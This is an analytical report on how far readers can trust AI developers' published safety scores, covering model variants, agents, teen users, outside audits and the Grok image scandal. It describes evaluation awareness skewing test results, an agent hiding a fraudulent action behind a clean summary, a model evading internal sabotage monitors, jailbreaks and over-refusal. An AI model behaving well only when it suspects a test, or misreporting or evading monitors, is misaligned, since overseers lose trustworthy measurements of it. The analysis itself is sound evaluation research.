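
### Variants and updates

Developers sometimes use one model's results to represent another. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI uses the ordinary model's safety results for GPT-5.5 Pro as well, as it did for GPT-5 Pro. It tests Pro separately only where it thinks Pro's extra computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This is clearer than for GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no results of its own. But readers still can't tell whether GPT-5.5 Pro's violation rate is higher or lower than the ordinary model's, which depends on how Pro chooses among its attempts.

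Fable and Mythos are one model sold under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A content score for the underlying model applies equally to both products, but they can respond very differently to a question about viruses.

For models that let users turn extended thinking on or off, Anthropic combines the results from both settings. Opus 5's score is therefore somewhere between the rates users would get with thinking on and with it off. Fable 5.1 always has thinking on, so its score reflects the only setting users have.

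ChatGPT may answer with a different model from the one the user chose. OpenAI has used a router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models. While that router was in use, a faster model's self-harm score was weak evidence of how ChatGPT would respond to someone in crisis.

Developers also change models after releasing them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers an update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, less than two months after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on the update. It compared the new version with the one from August 15 on its challenge set:

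| Category | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Exploitative sexual content | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The violation rate fell by 90% on mental health, from 72.7% to 7.4%, and by 95% on emotional reliance. These drops may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use, particularly if OpenAI chose prompts that the August version had handled badly. In its own summary, OpenAI says the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, which is still a large change.

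After this update, the August scores made ChatGPT look worse than it was. Old scores can also make a model look better than it is, as they did when ChatGPT's default model got worse on sexual content and gore in August 2026. Readers therefore can't tell from a score's age whether the current model is better or worse, and the model's name may not help. OpenAI published new results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7, 2026, 15 days after adding the two models to the Astra card, and the names stayed the same.

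### Long conversations and memory

Fable 5.1 does much better on single requests about suicide and self-harm than in long, difficult conversations, as it does on child safety. Through the API, it responded harmlessly to 99.30% of the single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the conversations. Part of this gap comes from the test, because Anthropic gives its simulated users goals and tactics, while most real people who talk to a chatbot for an hour are not trying to steer it towards harm.

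Reviewers found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist after a user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise, a difference that a test would not detect if it stopped at the first refusal.

A test that starts each conversation fresh could overstate or understate how often a product with memory breaks content policies, because information from earlier conversations may make the model more cautious or more likely to comply. OpenAI designed its "safety context" to make the model more cautious, but reports results only for conversations about self-harm and violence. Those results don't show how ordinary memory affects outputs in categories such as sexual content or harassment.

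### Tools and agents

A model that refuses to describe a crime may still help commit one if it has tools. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's actions on difficult examples from real use, including chats in which the model could act through connected services. A grader that sees only the final response could miss a violation, because an agent could send a fraudulent email and then write an acceptable summary of its work. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at recognising harmful requests of this kind.

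Anthropic's agent tests show that a chat score can be a poor predictor of how a model behaves with tools. Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, and ran each request ten times. In another test, it gave the models 112 harmful tasks to do on a computer, such as collecting data without permission. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards used in production.

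| Model | Harmless responses in chat, API | Malicious coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 94.67% | 90.3% | 85.71% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 83.6% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 90.7% | 84.68% |

All three models did worse with tools than in chat, so a reader who relied on the chat score would probably underestimate how often an agent breaks the policies. The models' ranking also changed between tests. Opus 5 was the worst of the three at refusing malicious coding requests and the best at refusing harmful computer tasks. The prompts differ between the tests, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the tools.

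The same trade-off with over-refusal appears here. Anthropic reports that, of the models it tested, Claude Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often.

### Users under 18

OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18, so a score from its adult tests doesn't measure whether ChatGPT follows the rules for teenagers. Under those rules, for example, the model should not engage in romantic roleplay with them or encourage age-restricted challenges. OpenAI found that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests for these users, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

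OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for under-18s in place. The scores therefore describe teenagers whom OpenAI has recognised as teenagers. Suppose the model breaks the teen rules on 5% of difficult prompts from those users but on 20% when it takes the user for an adult. If OpenAI fails to recognise one teenager in ten, the rate for teenagers as a whole is

90% × 5% + 10% × 20% = 6.5%

The published score makes the product look safer for teenagers than it is, and the gap grows as OpenAI mistakes more of them for adults.

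Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use claude.ai. Its child-safety tests mostly check whether the model would help an adult harm a child, so a good score on them is not evidence that the model is suitable for children. Businesses that offer Claude to minors must add their own safeguards.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. If it becomes more careful, the test will underestimate its violation rate in ordinary use.

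To study how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise tests, Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of the model in tests and in real conversations, then asked fresh copies of it to classify each one. The copies correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests, and mislabelled only 5.4% of the real conversations as tests. According to Williams and colleagues, the copies relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The mislabelled conversations mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

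These tests covered coding, mathematics, research questions, cheating on tasks and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, but not content policies. A prompt from OpenAI's challenge set should be harder to recognise as a test because it comes from a real conversation. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new responses to ordinary past conversations, copies of the model labelled only 5.1% of the results as tests. But a challenge set contains unusually many extreme requests, which might lead a model to suspect a test. Anthropic's multi-turn tests could be easier to recognise because another model writes the user's messages.

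A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested unprompted. In the tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 suspected an alignment test in its private reasoning in 26.8% of cases. The figure was 1.2% in the tests for cheating, zero in the coding, mathematics and research tests, and 0.018% in real conversations. These figures are probably underestimates, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

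The study measured recognition, not whether recognition makes a model refuse more harmful requests. To see how much this could matter, suppose a model violates the policy on 2% of prompts when it suspects a test and on 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 60% of the time, its measured rate will be

60% × 2% + 40% × 5% = 3.2%

although the rate for the same prompts from real users would be close to 5%. If a later model behaves identically but suspects a test 90% of the time, its measured rate will be 2.3%. The developer would report an improvement that no user would notice.

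A model could also refuse harmful requests less often in testing than in ordinary use, if it identifies them as tests and treats answering them as harmless. A developer could measure the effect by writing two versions of each harmful request, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like an ordinary conversation, and comparing the refusal rates.

### Reading one score

Take the 94% that Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.1 in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm.

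The tested model is the final snapshot of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and the score doesn't apply to that version.

The test used the claude.ai setting, with a nearly final system prompt and thinking switched on, but left out the real-time checks and later monitoring that Anthropic uses in production. The 60% figure is more relevant to a business using the bare model through the API.

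Claude Opus 4.6 writes the simulated users' messages. The product is for adults, so the score does not measure how the model treats teenagers.

The model behaved appropriately throughout 94% of the conversations, according to rules written for this subject. The margin of error is 7 points, so the true rate for conversations of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to almost 100%.

A journalist could therefore write that Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout about 94% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the users were simulated and the model had claude.ai's instructions but not its other safeguards. It would be wrong to write that claude.ai gives harmful advice to 6% of suicidal users.

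## How far outsiders can rely on a developer's own figures

Anthropic wrote the test behind Fable 5.1's 94% on suicide and self-harm, ran it, graded it and published the result. Anyone who goes from that number to a belief about how the model treats users is relying on four assumptions:

1. **Honesty:** the published figure is the one the developer obtained.
2. **Completeness:** the developer left out nothing that would change a reader's view.
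3. **Sound measurement:** the prompts, sample and grader were good enough for the figure to mean what it seems to mean.
4. **Relevance:** the figure describes what users meet in the product.

If a reader gives each of the four assumptions a 90% chance of being true, provided the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A reader can partly judge measurement and relevance from the published methods. Honesty and completeness are harder to judge, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

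### Honesty

A developer has reasons to want a good score. A bad one can delay a launch or be cited in a lawsuit, and the people running the tests work for the company that wants to release the model. Still, a developer seems much less likely to invent a score than to choose what to test and report so that the model looks good. Inventing one is risky because many employees may know the true figure, a false public statement can bring legal trouble, and anyone with API access may get results that contradict it. A developer can also get a better score legitimately by writing easier prompts.

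Employees are best placed to notice a false figure, so it matters whether they feel free to object. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, including Tomek Korbak, a core contributor to its deployment-simulation study. OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account, accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, and fear that its communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement.

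OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published scores that got worse, which is a sign of candour. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful requests that combine text and images, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also admits in the card's opening summary that Astra's private reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

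Developers also correct their figures. OpenAI replaced the misconfigured HealthBench scores in the Astra card 19 days after publication. The card's dated change log gave neither the old scores nor the size of the change, so a reader without a saved copy of the original can't tell whether the error had made the model look better than it was. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a similar entry, dated five days after publication, for four corrected results, including one on self-harm.

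The errors that Williams and colleagues list in their preregistered study are better evidence of honesty. One was the miscopied GPT-5.2 rate, which had made their method look better. Only someone with access to OpenAI's private traffic could have known it was wrong, but they disclosed it anyway.

A sceptic can reply that small admissions are cheap. A company that reports one slightly worse score out of eight looks trustworthy and loses almost nothing. How far an admission should move a reader depends on how likely a less candid company would be to make it too. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to publish everything or only what suits it. If a selective developer would still publish a small regression 80% of the time, seeing one raises the chance that the developer is candid only from 50% to

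0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%

Suppose a developer is equally likely to report every result or to report selectively. If a selective developer would publish a serious regression only 10% of the time, seeing one raises the chance that the developer reports everything from 50% to 91%. OpenAI's disclosure in August 2026 that violations on its hard sexual-content prompts had nearly tripled is therefore much stronger evidence of full reporting than Astra's small decline on image prompts.

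Developers also publish wrong figures by mistake. xAI disclosed in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that earlier cards had scored only the English prompts in a six-language test. Grok 4 Fast's apparently perfect score of 0.00 therefore covered only English. Across all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the forbidden requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off. xAI warns that these results are not directly comparable with the old ones, so they don't show that the new model was worse. An outsider could not have found the mistake without xAI's prompts and records.

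### Completeness

Most cards leave out information that a reader would need to check or interpret a score:

| Often missing | Why a reader needs it | Partial exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | To judge how hard and how realistic the test is | Anthropic's open-source test of political even-handedness |
| Sample sizes | To calculate sampling error | "Several thousand" prompts in xAI's older refusal test |
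| Error bars | To tell a real change from chance | Anthropic's multi-turn results; OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra |
| Grader accuracy | To correct for false alarms and missed violations | Almost none for content tests |
| Launch thresholds | To know what score would have stopped the release | Google confirms that it has some for child safety but doesn't publish them |

Developers have good reasons to keep their test prompts private. Published prompts can end up in training data, and prompts about weapons might help an attacker. These reasons don't apply to sample sizes or margins of error.

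Even rounding can hide failures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on the refusal test. If the test had 3,000 prompts, the model could have failed 14 of them (0.47%) and the rate would still round to 0.00. The test covers many kinds of crime, and a reader can't tell whether any failures were spread among them or concentrated in one. If all 14 were in a category with 250 prompts, the violation rate there would be 5.6%.

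Readers are even less likely to notice when a whole test is missing. Suppose a developer tests 12 categories, and the model fails 2% of the prompts in ten of them and 15% in the other two. If the developer publishes only the ten better results, each published number is accurate, but the average violation rate appears to be 2% when it is really 4.2%.

Developers sometimes release a model without publishing a safety report, at least at first. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI had published no system card for the model when it launched in July 2025. The card xAI later released is dated August 20.

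### Tests by outsiders

An outside test can expose an omission, and sometimes a false figure, but only if it measures nearly the same thing as the developer's test, and few outside tests do.

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Both companies used developer APIs with some safety filters relaxed. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* says they were looking for the most concerning things a model might do, not trying to recreate ordinary use.

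OpenAI's models of that period scored almost perfectly on its standard content test, but Anthropic found three of the four fairly willing to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often than o3, and that the help included detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI, in turn, found that the Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, a kind of caution that a test of over-refusal on sensitive topics wouldn't detect.

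OpenAI replied that GPT-5, released before the results came out, was substantially better at resisting misuse. Anthropic cautioned that the science of such evaluations was far from mature. The exercise was useful because each company used scenarios that the other had not written. It was not fully independent, since the two competitors agreed on the terms and each published its own findings.

AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, is closer to a standard exam. It has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, half of them public for practice and half secret for official grading. Language models grade the responses, and a model's mark depends on how its violation rate compares with that of a reference built from two small, openly available models. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "very good", with less than half the reference rate.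 GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were "good", which means between half and one and a half times that rate. No model was "excellent", which requires fewer than one violation per 1,000 responses. These models are now old, but the results show how different companies' models do on the same secret prompts, which developers' own cards usually can't show.

Government institutes mostly test for severe risks. In September 2025 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival, which is a reason to treat its figures with some care. But DeepSeek had reported in its own paper that jailbreaks greatly increased R1's unsafe responses, so the centre and the developer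 broadly agreed.

The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A model can have a low violation rate on ordinary requests and still have a universal jailbreak, whether experts need minutes or hours to find it.

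Campaign groups usually report much higher rates of harmful responses than developers do. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 53% of GPT-5's responses harmful and 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI answered that the group had used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and that the test did not reflect improvements from early October.

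With 120 prompts, the margin of error on the 53% is about nine percentage points. The group's headline finding, that the newer model was worse, is less certain than the 53%, because the ten-point gap between the two models could easily be due to chance if their failures were unrelated.

### How much of the gap comes from the prompts

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 are much lower than the campaign group's. Williams and colleagues report that the Thinking model had a violation rate of 5.1% on the self-harm challenge set, and a prevalence of 5.6 self-harm violations per 100,000 responses in ordinary use. The group's 53% is about ten times the challenge-set rate and more than 9,000 times the prevalence.

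The campaign group's prompts explain much of the difference. Most users never ask for anything like them, so comparing the group's results with OpenAI's prevalence figure gives almost no indication of whether that figure is right. The comparison with the challenge set is fairer, but it can't separate the effect of harder prompts from that of a stricter rule. For example, a campaign group may count a fictional suicide note as harmful when the developer's policy allows it.

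Running both sets of prompts under both rules would separate the two causes. Suppose a readers' group reports that a model spoils *The Lamp at Harrow Pier* in half its tests, while the developer reports 5%. The group counts any hint about the killer as a spoiler, and the developer counts only a name:

| | Developer's rule | Readers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's prompts | 5% | 12.5% |
| Readers' prompts | 20% | 50% |

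Here the readers' prompts multiply the violation rate by four and their rule multiplies it by 2.5, which explains the whole tenfold gap. Neither side has published a false number. For GPT-5, only the top-left and bottom-right cells have published figures, and the set-ups also differed.

xAI's own results confirm that a change of test can make a very large difference. Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.00 on the refusal set, where each item is a single forbidden request. In xAI's automated audit, another model builds detailed scenarios that put pressure on Grok, and there Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat cases. Grok 4.1 did so in 33%. An outsider who got 14% or 33% would not have caught xAI in a lie. On the other hand, a reader of the 0.00 alone would have had a poor idea of how the model behaves under pressure, which is a failure of completeness.

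### Grok and the images of early 2026

xAI's model cards contain some of the best refusal scores that any developer has published. These are the results for text requests in four of them:

| Card | Forbidden requests answered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 0.00 | English only |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 0.07 with reasoning, 0.05 without | Six languages |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0.00 | Six languages |
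| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.93% overall; 0.00% in a separate child-safety test | Six languages for the overall figure |

The policy behind the first score lists creating child sexual abuse material as its first prohibited activity. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI also describes input filters for such material. It reports how often its filters missed requests about biology (3%) and chemistry (0%), but gives no figure for the filter on child sexual abuse material.

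The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) is the fullest public account of how people used Grok to undress others in photographs. Grok had been able to make images since 2024, and in July 2025 xAI gave it a new image model, Grok Imagine, that better preserved a real person's face. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X. Within days, users were getting Grok to undress photographs of real women and children. xAI told the commissioner it began investigating on December 28. It blocked these requests on the public @Grok account on January 8 and on its other services on January 14.

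Several outsiders counted the images that Grok posted on X. The New York Times (2026) found more than 4.4 million in nine days and estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The newspaper used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand (*Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*).

The Center for Countering Digital Hate had an OpenAI model assess a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million Grok images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the model classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which led to the estimate of three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000.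 With sampling error alone, that total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Grading errors could widen the range. If the model wrongly flagged one image in 1,000, about 20 of the 101 would be errors.

A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images. None of these percentages is a violation rate, because an adult who asks for a picture of herself in a swimsuit may not be breaking any rule, and a grader can't tell from an image whether the person in it consented. But xAI's policies forbid sexualised images of children, and the commissioner notes that the companies did not deny that such images were present.

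None of the four cards reports a test of generated images. The Grok 4.20 card, published three months after the scandal, describes a model that produces text and makes images through a separate tool, Grok Imagine. The card's safety tests don't cover that tool's output, so the refusal scores can be accurate despite the flood of images. But anyone who applied the 0.00 to Grok the product would have been badly wrong about the category that most people consider the worst.

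A simple image test might not have caught the problem either. xAI told the commissioner that users had avoided its safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Developers also publish cards when they release models, but a new button triggered this problem. xAI had made no separate privacy assessment of the @Grok account because, it said, the account only offered another way to use existing features. The commissioner disagreed, because @Grok posted its images where anyone could see them. If the images had been private, the commissioner would have had far less evidence, because outsiders could not have counted them and xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images made in its standalone app.

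X Corp., the sister company that runs X, later reported that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner pointed out that it was unclear what total had been halved. The claim would fit a fall from two million to one million or from 20 to ten.

Reuters reporters also tested the new restrictions, in an investigation summarised in *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026). They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and stated that the subjects did not consent. Grok produced sexualised versions in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 late in the month. xAI replied with its standard message to the press, "Legacy Media Lies". The difference from 0.00 comes from testing images instead of text, not from harder prompts, since the reporters said openly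 what was wrong with their requests.

The campaign group Common Sense Media (2026) reported that Grok did not effectively identify teenagers and produced harmful content even with "Kids Mode" switched on. None of the four cards has a test for younger users.

### What social media companies tried

Meta faced the same doubts about its figures several years earlier. It estimates the prevalence of forbidden content on Facebook by sampling views and having reviewers label what people saw. In late 2020, it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. Critics had no way to check such estimates, so Meta paid the accounting firm EY to assess its figures for the last quarter of 2021 and published the result in May 2022.

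EY checked whether Meta had calculated the figures by its own stated criteria, and concluded that they were fairly stated "in all material respects". This is good evidence that Meta reported the figures honestly, but little evidence that they give a complete picture, because EY took Meta's choice of measures as given. It did not assess whether the rules defined hate speech well or whether a different measure would have made Facebook look worse.

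Facebook often reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found about 97% before any user complained. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee, contained an internal estimate that the company removed only 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the site. Both figures could be true. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, of which software found 39, the first rate is 97.5% and the second is 4%. Facebook responded that prevalence was the better measure, since the company also makes hateful posts less visible without removing them. That argument is reasonable, but the public would not have known about the lower figure without the leak.

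The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess their risks and pay for an independent audit every year, but this did not prevent the Grok episode. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce its existing ones, and treats the European Commission's investigation of Grok as a test of whether it will enforce them.

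### Transparency indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known effort by researchers to score companies on how much they disclose. It awards one point for each of 100 items of information. In the December 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed many of the items. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* goes through xAI's result item by item, including a zero on the item about the main sources of user data behind its model.

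No company scored above a C+ that same month in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which experts grade safety practices as well as disclosure.

A transparency index is a rough measure of how completely a company reports. A company earns the point for publishing an evaluation result even if the result is bad or wrong. Many of the points are for other disclosures, such as training data and energy use, so a company could raise its score a lot without publishing anything new about violations. Readers have reason to expect omissions from a company that scores low, but a high score doesn't make a particular violation rate more likely to be true.

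### What would justify more trust

Frozen private test sets would make it harder for developers to tune a model to the test or change the prompts without saying so. An outside body would write the prompts, keep them secret and give the same ones to every company's models for several years. AILuminate already does part of this by keeping half of its prompts secret. Testing a model through an API sends the prompts to the developer's servers, so the developer would have to agree not to keep them or train on them. Models may also eventually score too well for the test to tell them apart. The outside body could manage this by replacing a quarter of the prompts each year and running older models on the new ones to keep scores comparable.

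A developer that prefers its own test could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single prompt. An auditor could later use the code to confirm that the test had not changed, but not that the developer had kept the test out of the model's training data.

**Forecasts checked after release** can publicly show that a developer was wrong. Public registration fixed the dates of the GPT-5.4 forecasts and made later changes visible, but OpenAI measured the outcomes itself, so outsiders have to trust the measured outcomes as well as the forecasts. An auditor who drew the sample of real conversations would remove much of that problem.

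Auditing a grader would take a fairly modest amount of work. Independent people would label a random sample of responses, including ones the grader had passed, without knowing its verdicts. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, they would need around 140 true violations, which means labelling about 1,400 responses from a challenge set where 10% are violations. The developer could publish the resulting error rates without revealing any prompts.

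**Outside access** is the only one of these measures that deals directly with missing results. Outsiders can already run public conversations, such as those in WildChat, through a model, but to find out which tests a company ran and chose not to publish, an auditor needs the company's internal log of evaluations. If a developer had run 200 tests and left ten with bad results out of the system card, an auditor who checked 30 random tests from the log against the card would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one omission. The log would have to be complete, so the testing software should write it automatically.

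The Canadian commissioner similarly recommended that a qualified independent party audit Grok's safeguards every year, with statistics on how well they work, until the problem of sexualised deepfakes is fully resolved. xAI and X Corp. disputed the findings and declined to suspend image generation in the meantime, but they committed to the audits.
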